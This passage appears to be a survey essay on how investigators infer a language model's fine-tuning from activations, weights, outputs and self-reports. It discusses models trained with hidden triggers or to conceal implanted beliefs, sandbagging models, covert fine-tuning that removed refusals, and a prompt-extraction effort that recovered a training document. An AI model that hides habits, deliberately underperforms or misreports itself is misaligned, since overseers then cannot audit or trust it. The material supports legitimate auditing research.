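She could question the fine-tuned model, but it may reveal its training only in reply to a question she would never think to ask. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead compared the models' activations, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It works because fine-tuning on a narrow subject also changes how a model processes unrelated text.

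The investigator runs both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At a layer halfway through the network, she records the activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position j she then calculates

δⱼ = average over all texts of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out in the average, leaving a shift that appears in the fine-tuned model whatever the input. Later positions carry some of the same signal, but usually less.

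Each δ is a long list of numbers, so the next step is to translate it into words. One tool, the logit lens, treats δ as the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most probable. Another, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt in which the model has been repeating tokens, and records which token the model produces. Patchscope worked better. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, its top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Depending on the model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject.

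The investigator can also add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. This technique, called steering, exaggerates the shift. She uses the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?" In general, the steered replies closely resembled the training data.

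### What an agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which made them behave badly on other subjects too. Six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

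The researchers gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models a few questions. A second agent got ordinary replies to the same requests instead of the readings, and could ask up to 50 questions. Another language model graded both agents' descriptions of the training from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject (grade 2 or more) | High grade (4 or more) |
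|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The lowest figure cannot be a simple count of models, because one model in 33 would be 3 per cent. The gap is still very large. It was smallest for the models with a secret word, because they openly told the agents about the guessing game.

For the false facts, the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the subject, such as cake baking. Higher grades required particular claims, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The readings therefore revealed the subject of the training much more reliably than its details.

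The original model can be an earlier ancestor rather than the immediate parent. For five of the false-fact subjects, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent's grades were about the same. The narrow fine-tune had come last, and its effect dominated the difference.

### Whether the model uses the difference

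A direction in the activations might be readable without affecting the model's predictions. To check, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the fine-tuning data and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

new activation = P × original activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation

P is a matrix that keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if activations had two coordinates and δ pointed along the first, an original activation of (1, 4) and a fine-tuned one of (3, 5) would give a new activation of (1, 5).

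Replacing activations along this direction raised the loss on the training data in all three models tested, so the models had been using the direction to predict their training texts. Replacing activations along directions taken from unrelated pairs of tokens usually made almost no difference. On ordinary text, replacement along the original direction lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. In a Gemma model it raised the loss slightly, but so did replacement along the unrelated directions.

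Minder and colleagues conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by assigning higher probability to cake-related words in every context, and the training set contains no texts on other subjects to correct this.

### Mixing in other data

If this explanation is right, adding other training data should weaken the signal, and it did. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about one set of false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the signal considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2.

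The signal may have weakened partly because the models learned less. In the Llama model, it fell to the level of an untrained model at the one-to-ten mix, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models had a milder version of the same problem. Broad chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable signal.

A later method, however, recovers more from the same kind of model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, without using their activations. The researchers recommend running both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 texts, noting at each position the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and counting which tokens appear most often. This exposes changes too small to affect what the model writes. The method found more relevant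 tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mix they tried, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning document, and agents using it got better grades. The failure at equal amounts was therefore partly due to the lens.

Kocher and colleagues also examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had then trained it to hide the beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to compare the tokens with. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" could follow it up with questions, but would not know what the model had learned about chocolate. Some matches are loose, such as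 "math" for a belief about reassuring people that mathematics is difficult.

Another approach, the natural language autoencoder, produces whole sentences. One model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, so training rewards informative descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such a system the difference between two models' activations, although it had trained only on single activations from the original model. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the models that had one. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On the models trained on bad advice, the method did better than questioning alone but worse than the best diffing methods.

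### One conversation among millions

Averaging over unrelated text shows what the training examples had in common. Ana's conversation shares its format, and perhaps a polite reply, with millions of others, but very few of them mention a cancelled flight to Lisbon. The difference between the two models would therefore mostly reflect the shared features, and the results for broad chat training suggest that little of it would be readable.

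If an airline fine-tuned a model only on its own customer-service chats, an investigator might well recover the words "flight", "refund" and "cancelled". Those words would describe thousands of other conversations as accurately as Ana's. The method would be most likely to work on an adapter trained only on her conversations. Even then it might fail, because Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakened the signal.

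Choosing suitable text to run through the models could help reveal rarer content. When Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, words for colours appeared among the top tokens, matching a belief about Spanish answers that contain a colour. Similarly, text about stranded travellers might bring out "Lisbon" where random web pages would not. But to choose such text, an investigator must already suspect what the content is.

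### Inference from the weights

Some methods examine the weight update directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight difference as a sum of outer products, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is its paired output direction, and σ is the pair's strength. The claim is that the strongest pairs correspond to the main abilities that fine-tuning introduced, and that an investigator can use them to monitor or steer the model.

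These pairs look like the cues and corrections that training adds to a matrix, but they aren't the original ones. In the earlier example, where two events shared a matrix, decomposing it gives a single cue direction, (0.2, −0.6), which belongs to neither event. With millions of examples, the strongest directions would likewise reflect the sum of the updates, not the content of any one.

An adapter's weights can also indicate what kind of data it trained on. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to read adapters without running the models they belong to. Infinitely many pairs of matrices A and B have the same product, so two adapters that make identical updates can store quite different matrices. *W2T* therefore first decomposes each update into singular values and directions, which gives all these pairs the same description.

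The network learned from adapters with known training data and then had to identify attributes of the data behind new ones. The researchers scored it by AUC, where 50 per cent is chance:

| Training data of the adapters | Attribute to identify | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Facial features | 90% |
| Photographs of birds | Traits of the species | 74% |
| Short texts | Emotions expressed | 61% |

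The result for text is the one relevant to conversations, and it is weak. The network was much better at predicting how well an adapter would score on a set of science questions, with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. An adapter's weights can therefore be a good guide to what it does but reveal little about the texts it was trained on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) addresses the related question of how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator.

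*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of data in a fine-tune. It uses the weights from before and after training, along with sample texts from each category that might have been in the data. It blends the two sets of weights to create 15 intermediate models, then measures how far a training step on each sample would move each model towards the final weights. Categories that made up more of the training data should give larger values, and a small network converts these values into estimated shares.

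The researchers tested this on 40 known mixtures for each of four datasets, with categories such as news topics. The average error in a category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Adding up membership inference results gave average errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, and guessing equal shares gave 15.4. The intermediate models worked better than real ones saved during training, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the noise in real training.

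To make these estimates, the investigator must know the possible categories, have samples of each, and fine-tune other models on known mixtures to train the converting network. Without that network, the errors were 8.6 and 12.7 points. A single conversation among a million makes up 0.0001 per cent of the data, far below any of these errors.

Another reason for caution about single texts is that a document that fits the weight change very well may be a poor guide to the training data as a whole. Morris and colleagues searched for substitute training documents. When they picked the ones that individually matched the weight change best, the resulting news classifier was only 48 per cent accurate, worse than with random documents. Such a selection tends to contain many near-copies. Their successful classifier came from documents whose *combined* effect matched the weight change.

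### Training data in a model's own output

A model can also reproduce its fine-tuning data with almost no prompting. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected a million texts that OLMo 2 13B wrote without being given a subject. They compared each one with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning, which its developers had published. The usual test, which compares strings of characters, found almost no matches. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, found at least ten times as many.

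In one match, the model reproduced the question and correct answer of a multiple-choice arithmetic problem from its training data, but with different wrong options. The two versions had a similarity of 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning. Neither "verbatim" nor "gist" quite describes this match.

A model trained by reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Its probability of generating some questions had risen from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, even though this kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to write the questions. Barbero and colleagues do not establish the cause, and they acknowledge that a model might produce a question like one in the training data because it has learned the style.

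A close match in meaning is weaker evidence of memory than the reproduction of a planted code. Even when the researchers gave OLMo 2 a prompt that was not specific to chat data, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857, against 0.892 with their usual method. They counted a match as memorised only if it scored above 0.95, but a model trained without a particular arithmetic problem might still write one very like it.

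The model also reproduced some examples much more readily than others, especially those that appeared in several versions in the data or resembled texts from earlier training. Ana's story has neither advantage, unless many travellers told nearly the same story.

The researchers could recognise the matches only because they had the training set. An investigator without it who saw the model write a message about a cancelled flight to Lisbon could not tell from the message alone whether it came from a real conversation. The method also requires control over the format of the prompt, which users normally have only with open models.

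## What models say about their training when simply asked

Ana can only ask the assistant what it learned, because she cannot compare two sets of weights or read a model's activations. Most experiments on this kind of question have used habits, which are easy to train into a model and to measure.

### Habits that models can name

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a habit, but never on a description of it. Some models learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward, to smaller but certain rewards. The training data did not label either kind of option as risky, yet the models could report their preference for risk when asked. Others learned to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word without using the word or letting the person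 guess it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these three experiments on openly available models. They trained adapters of two sizes and measured how many of each model's answers showed awareness of its habit:

| Habit | Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | Larger adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | 100% | 100% |
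| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

They give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so some of these answers may be guesses, especially where the question offered only two options. But their closest substitute for a control is reassuring, because when they steered a model with a vector from one habit and asked about another, only 10 to 22 per cent of its answers described the habit they asked about.

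The questions also contained strong hints. One told the model that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked which way. Another listed ten words, including "ring", and asked which one the model wanted the user to say. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model would answer a question without hints, such as "what did you just learn?"

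### How a habit can become a self-description

A model can say that it takes risks without having kept any of its training examples, because training can combine many examples into one general fact. A person who says the same may be thinking of particular bets.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed this with facts about the world. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, including Paris, which was labelled "City 50337". The known cities paired with Paris were all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. Each model trained on about 5,000 distances per hidden city, and no single distance identified a hidden city. Afterwards the models could name the cities, their countries and their typical foods more often than a baseline that allowed for a general tendency to answer "Paris". In another task, the models learned how biased a coin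 was from more than 100 separate flips.

The model more likely learned the identity of the city during training than worked it out when asked, from distances it recalled. Treutlein and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely. When they put up to 200 of the training texts into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, so it probably couldn't do so from distances it only partly remembered. However, they did not let the model reason step by step about the texts in the prompt, which might have helped. This kind of learning was also unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task.

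In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added to the model's activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of tokens, the additions pointed in almost the same or opposite directions. For a model trained to be cautious, the top ten tokens that the logit lens gave for this direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet".

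The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single trained steering vector, which they added at the last token before the model's answer. On the risk task, this worked at least as well as an adapter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had an internal representation of risk before fine-tuning, and that many of its later computations use it. Strengthening that representation would change both the options the model chooses and how it describes itself, even if the model kept no record of any individual gamble.

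An assistant trained on thousands of chats with stranded travellers about trains might truthfully say it is keen on trains and still be unable to tell Ana, one of those travellers, anything about her trip.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector could also reproduce most of the self-descriptions in the insecure code and Make Me Say experiments. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which the researchers take as evidence that models have no general representation of self-awareness. This is weak evidence by itself, because Wang and colleagues found that repeated training on the *same* mathematical function could also produce quite different vectors. Better evidence is that one habit's vector did not produce the other habit's self-description.

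### Habits that models follow but cannot name

Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt and tested whether the models could report having such a trigger. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the results. Their models responded almost perfectly to the trigger in new examples but did worse than the original model when asked about it.

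Fine-tuning can even make a habit harder for a model to report. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another learned through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for each ingredient it left out.

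| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients it said it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Included at least one when listing what a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row suggests a reason. Training had made the ingredients' names less likely even when the question was about someone else's cooking. A model can report a taste for risk in words that its training probably made more likely, but to report that it avoids garlic, it has to use a word that its training made less likely. The same kind of general shift could therefore help with the first self-description and prevent the second. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the supervised training did not help.

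Agarwal argues that the model could still access its constraints, because its answers about individual dishes predicted with 87.8 per cent accuracy which ingredients it would leave out. A predictor based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient reached 77.4 per cent. But in that test the model avoided garlic in 19 per cent of dishes, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90 per cent of the time. The test probably used another version of the model or another kind of prompt, so I would not put much weight on it.

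### Knowledge of oneself and knowledge of AI in general

A model's description of itself can also be correct because the model has learned how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They used six small and medium-sized models, and three leading models both with and without reasoning.

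One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation, r, between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour.

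| Information in the question | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The leading models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves than the smaller ones.

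The score was 0.04 partly because models often denied the behaviour altogether. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject, and a constant prediction scores zero. For harmful behaviours, models also predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A low score means little if all the models behave alike, because each model then has almost no distinctive behaviour to report. That was true of the ability tests, but on evaluations of how agents follow company policies, as much as 97 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Self-reports on those evaluations still scored only 0.01 and 0.08.

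A written record was more useful. When a model could see its own measured behaviour in other situations, its predictions reached 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same record of that model's behaviour, so the useful information was in the record and any capable reader could use it.

Blandfort and Pawar found one small sign of something more specific. After they removed what they could predict from other models' behaviour, the answers of models that had seen the test questions still correlated with those models' own behaviour at 0.12. This could reflect self-knowledge or a better general reading of the questions than the other models' behaviour provided.

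Questionnaires give similar results. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The average correlation between their answers and people's ratings of their behaviour was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The main exception was verbosity, at 0.40.

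### Self-ratings that follow fine-tuning

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes another experiment, which seems to point the other way. Narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly on other subjects, as it did in the models trained on bad advice. To produce this effect, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it.

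At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, counting the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. One was indirect: the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for the three sizes were:

| Most recent training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
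|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had a measured harmfulness of 0.07. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. But the self-ratings were least accurate where false reassurance would matter most. After training on correct trivia answers, the smaller models rated themselves much safer than before, though they were still quite harmful.

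The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose a model gives in to objections on 5 per cent of history questions, 10 per cent of law questions and 15 per cent of physics questions, and fine-tuning raises these rates to 60, 70 and 80 per cent. If it says "rarely" for all three subjects before training and "often" for all three afterwards, its answers reflect the change. But Blandfort and Pawar would score it at zero both times, because its answers don't distinguish between the subjects. A model's self-reports can therefore reflect a large change in its overall behaviour without helping to predict what it will do in a particular situation.

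It is also unclear how much of the change in ratings concerned the model itself. Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask GPT-4.1 about AI assistants in general. If fine-tuning had made the model rate all assistants as more harmful, its self-ratings would have risen too. The trivia models had also learned to answer questions wrongly, and a model that reversed its old answers would switch from "harmless" to "harmful". Reversed answers can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have picked up the harmful self-description itself in fine-tuning.

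The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from predictions about a single reply. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own replies. These models predicted their replies better than other models trained on the same data did, and adapted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models did, even without such training. One task was to name the fifth word of a reply without writing the reply first.

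Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might predict its reply to a single prompt more easily than its rate of some behaviour across many situations. When a model processes a prompt, its activations may already contain information about the reply it is about to write, but the activations for any one prompt do not contain a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models had partly learned to describe their earlier versions.

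Even an accurate prediction about a single reply may come from a simple association. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. The model then got better at giving the right word when asked what its first word would be, although it had not been trained on that question. They had restricted its answers to the 50 possible words. Since the question was about a prompt from training, it may have cued the same word as the prompt itself.

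### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 could recite

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system message, the standing instructions that the company adds to the prompt. Some replies included a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss eventually obtained a training document of about 14,000 tokens on the model's character and values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss as saying that he regenerated one reply ten times and found no difference except a missing parenthesis.

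Weiss had no original to compare the text with, so he had to judge it by its consistency. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul*, Reddit users obtained identical passages. Weiss also made the model continue past the apparent end of the document 20 times, and the continuations did not agree, as one would expect if the memorised text stopped there. He still could not rule out that the model was inventing the same document each time.

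Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful". *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a document of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026. Askell had said that the text was still changing, so the published version cannot be used to check the wording of the one used in training.

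The case shows that a model can reproduce a long training text from its weights, but it is not evidence that the model recalled being trained on it. In the replies that first caught Weiss's attention, the model got most of the words right but wrongly presented the document as part of its system message. To report the training, it would have needed information about the process as well as the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a model to name the stage at which it had learned an alias, but only after training it on labelled examples.

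Even a true statement about training could come from the text alone. The document opens with "Claude is trained by Anthropic", so a model that had memorised it could correctly say who trained it without any information about how or when it was trained.

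## Training models to describe their own weight changes

Models describe their training unreliably when simply asked, and some deny habits they clearly have. Researchers have therefore tried training models to describe how fine-tuning changed them. They fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a different change chosen in advance, and write a description of each change. They then train a single adapter meant to make any copy describe its own change, and test it on copies kept out of its training.

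### One adapter for many copies

Let θ₀ be the original model's weights and Δθᵢ the weight update that produced copy number i. The researchers ask this copy a question qᵢ, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer. With n copies, they train the adapter A to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, θ₀ + Δθᵢ + A)

Here p is the probability that copy i, with the adapter added, assigns to the whole correct answer. The loss is low only if every copy assigns a high probability to its own description. Training changes only A.

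Suppose one copy of a model has learned to mention basketball in its replies and another has learned to mention opera. Both copies receive the same question and the same adapter, so if one answers "basketball" and the other "opera", the difference must come from their weight updates. The adapter might still have memorised the answers for the copies in its training set, so only results on new copies can show that it has learned anything more general.

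### Hidden topics and news headlines

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 copies, each fond of a different topic, such as jazz documentaries or the Roman Senate. To make the topics hard to find, they trained each copy to mention its topic only when the user's message contained a secret trigger, and otherwise to answer as the original model would. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies and tested it on the other 100. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for their similarity to the real topic. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

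| Method | Grade |
|---|---|
| Asking the copy directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Guessing from its replies to 20 questions that included the trigger | 4.73 |
| Asking with the adapter added, without the trigger | 4.76 |

The adapter therefore did as well as an investigator who already knew the trigger. With only 36 training copies its grade was 2.32, so it needed a lot of training data. It also worked with unfamiliar kinds of trigger. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the test copies instead of giving them small adapters, the grade fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

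A second experiment is closer to Ana's case because it involved events. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, a language model wrote 100 short news stories, spreading the content over several sentences so that no sentence resembled the headline. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set of stories and trained an adapter on 8,760 of the copies. They then applied the adapter to the remaining 100 and asked for their headlines. The average grade was 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. Without the adapter, copies asked the same question scored 1.00, the lowest possible grade. But the content was not very well hidden. When the researchers gave the copies the request from their training, "Please generate a short news story", and had another model summarise the result, the grades were 3.65 and 4.11.

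Some of the wrong answers kept the outline of an event but changed its facts. One headline was about officials diverting library funds to road repairs, and the copy's answer was that officials had delayed road repairs after funds were redirected. Another copy turned a campaign to remove armed officers from schools into one to remove school uniforms. An investigator without the headlines could not have told these answers from the correct ones.

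Each adapter learned to report only one kind of change and did not transfer to the other task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than asking the model directly.

Goel and colleagues trained further adapters to state the three-digit code in each copy's trigger, but these got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. A three-digit code carries only about 10 bits of information, while picking one topic from their list of 7,930 takes about 13, so the amount of information cannot explain the failure. They suggest that a copy can reveal its topic by producing a variant of the behaviour it learned, but that revealing the code would require working backwards from a mechanism that only recognises it.

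### More kinds of habit in a larger model

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and a wider range of habits. They made 682 copies of the model, with habits from eight categories, including harmless quirks, harmful role-play, habits with a trigger, and simple rules such as always choosing the cheapest house. They trained their main adapter on six of these categories. They also added a second training stage, in which they graded the adapter's descriptions of some held-back copies and made accurate descriptions more probable than invented ones.

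The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as excessive deference to the user, and then trained not to admit them. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without special tools, and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right in 59 per cent of cases with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best other method that used the model's internals. These figures measure how often the agent identified the habit, not how often the model's own answers were correct.

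Another test used a model with 52 habits that exploited the supposed preferences of reward models, similar to the one that Kocher and colleagues examined. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a habit the model had generalised to without direct training. This is impressive for an adapter trained to report one habit per copy, but the model never stated the aim behind the habits, which was to score well with reward models. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 52 habits a model with none of them would report with the adapter.

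The adapter also helped expose covert fine-tuning that had stopped models refusing harmful requests. With it, seven of nine such models described their fine-tuning correctly at least once, but none mentioned the disguise used in the requests. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the disguise was named only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. The same explanation may apply to the codes in the earlier experiment, which also appeared only in users' messages.

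Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions for new copies with familiar kinds of habit rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. Without an adapter, that share stayed below 10 per cent at every size. More varied training also helped, though less on unfamiliar models. Training on seven categories instead of one raised the score on familiar kinds of habit from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, the share of correct answers from this smaller model rose from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five categories but did not improve further with more.

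With an adapter, a model can also describe some changes that happened before the researchers made their copies. When the model had either of two AuditBench habits before the adapter's training began, it described the habit in 8 or 10 per cent of its answers, depending on the habit. When the habit was added later, the figures were 22 and 26 per cent. Without the adapter, the figures were zero. A model might therefore find it harder to report a trace from an older update than one from the latest, even if both have the same effect on its behaviour.

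### Reports of habits that a model does not have

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters often make models report habits they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set. This was especially common when they added an adapter to the original model, which had no implanted habits.

The problem shows up in the test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. The test used two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, along with an adapter whose own training had included examples of sandbagging. The two models claimed to sandbag in 33.0 per cent of their answers, while comparable models that did not sandbag made the same claim in 15.8 per cent. A single claim should therefore only about double the odds that the model sandbags. If one model in 100 sandbags, the claim raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 2.

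The claims were also wrong in their details. A model might say that it would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. Sandbagging took that form in the adapter's training but not in the model being tested. Shenoy and colleagues counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, even if its details were wrong. They warn that the adapter may have responded to some other feature that these models shared with its training examples, and they had no harmless model of the right kind for comparison.

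The wording of the questions may have made matters worse. One question was which potentially harmful tendency was most characteristic of the model, which assumes that it has one. An adapter trained almost entirely on models with something to report also gets little practice in answering "nothing". In another version of the training, the researchers added yes-or-no questions about whether a copy had a particular habit. Accuracy on these exceeded 90 per cent, but an investigator has to think of a habit before asking about it.

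### Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a harder test. They wanted a model to state a particular fact or habit in full, without a hint in the question, and to invent nothing when there was nothing to report. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B, which they call the Reader, adjusting all its weights rather than a small adapter. For each training example, they added one weight update to the Reader, asked it what had changed, and adjusted its own weights to make the correct description more probable. They then removed the update and added another.

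Each update taught either one fact or one habit. The facts came from question sets in science and general knowledge, and the researchers reworded each fact as eight question-and-answer pairs. For each habit, they wrote eight conversations in which the assistant's reply showed the habit without any hint of it in the user's message. They trained the Reader on 8,592 updates of each type and held back 100 of each for the test.

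They also checked that every update had worked, keeping a fact only if the original model could not answer a question about it and the updated model could. Any fact that the Reader failed to describe was therefore present in the update.

Chen and colleagues used a pool of 224 questions, including a request to summarise the knowledge change the model had just experienced. They chose the questions independently of what the update contained, so a question gave no clue to the answer. Formally, a question is cue-free when I(M; K) = 0, meaning that the question M and the content K have no mutual information. Goel and colleagues' question about topics also meets this condition, since it was the same for every copy, but the model can tell from it that the answer should be a topic.

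A quarter of each training batch consisted of controls, in which the update was either empty or random noise. The Reader learned to answer that it had found nothing new in these cases, and the loss on both kinds of control fell quickly in training. An investigator would most need to know how often the finished Reader invents a change when given an empty or random update, but the paper does not report this.

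In the main test, the Reader made 100 attempts to describe each held-out update, and another language model judged them. A description of a fact could pass only if it included the fact's subject, the claim about that subject, and any necessary qualification. At least one of the 100 attempts passed for 2 per cent of the knowledge updates and 16 per cent of the behaviour updates.

These figures are far too low for the Reader to be useful in practice. An update that it described correctly in only 1 of every 100 attempts on average would still have had a 63 per cent chance of passing, and the true rate for most updates was probably lower. Even when one attempt was right, an investigator who didn't know the answer couldn't have told which one it was. The paper also doesn't report the pass rate for 100 attempts made with the wrong update, so some of the correct descriptions of habits may have been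 lucky guesses at common habits.

The updated models could answer a question about each of those 100 facts, but the Reader could state only two of them without a cue. The update contained enough information to answer a question that named the subject, but rarely enough for a description that also had to supply the subject.

### What the swapped updates add

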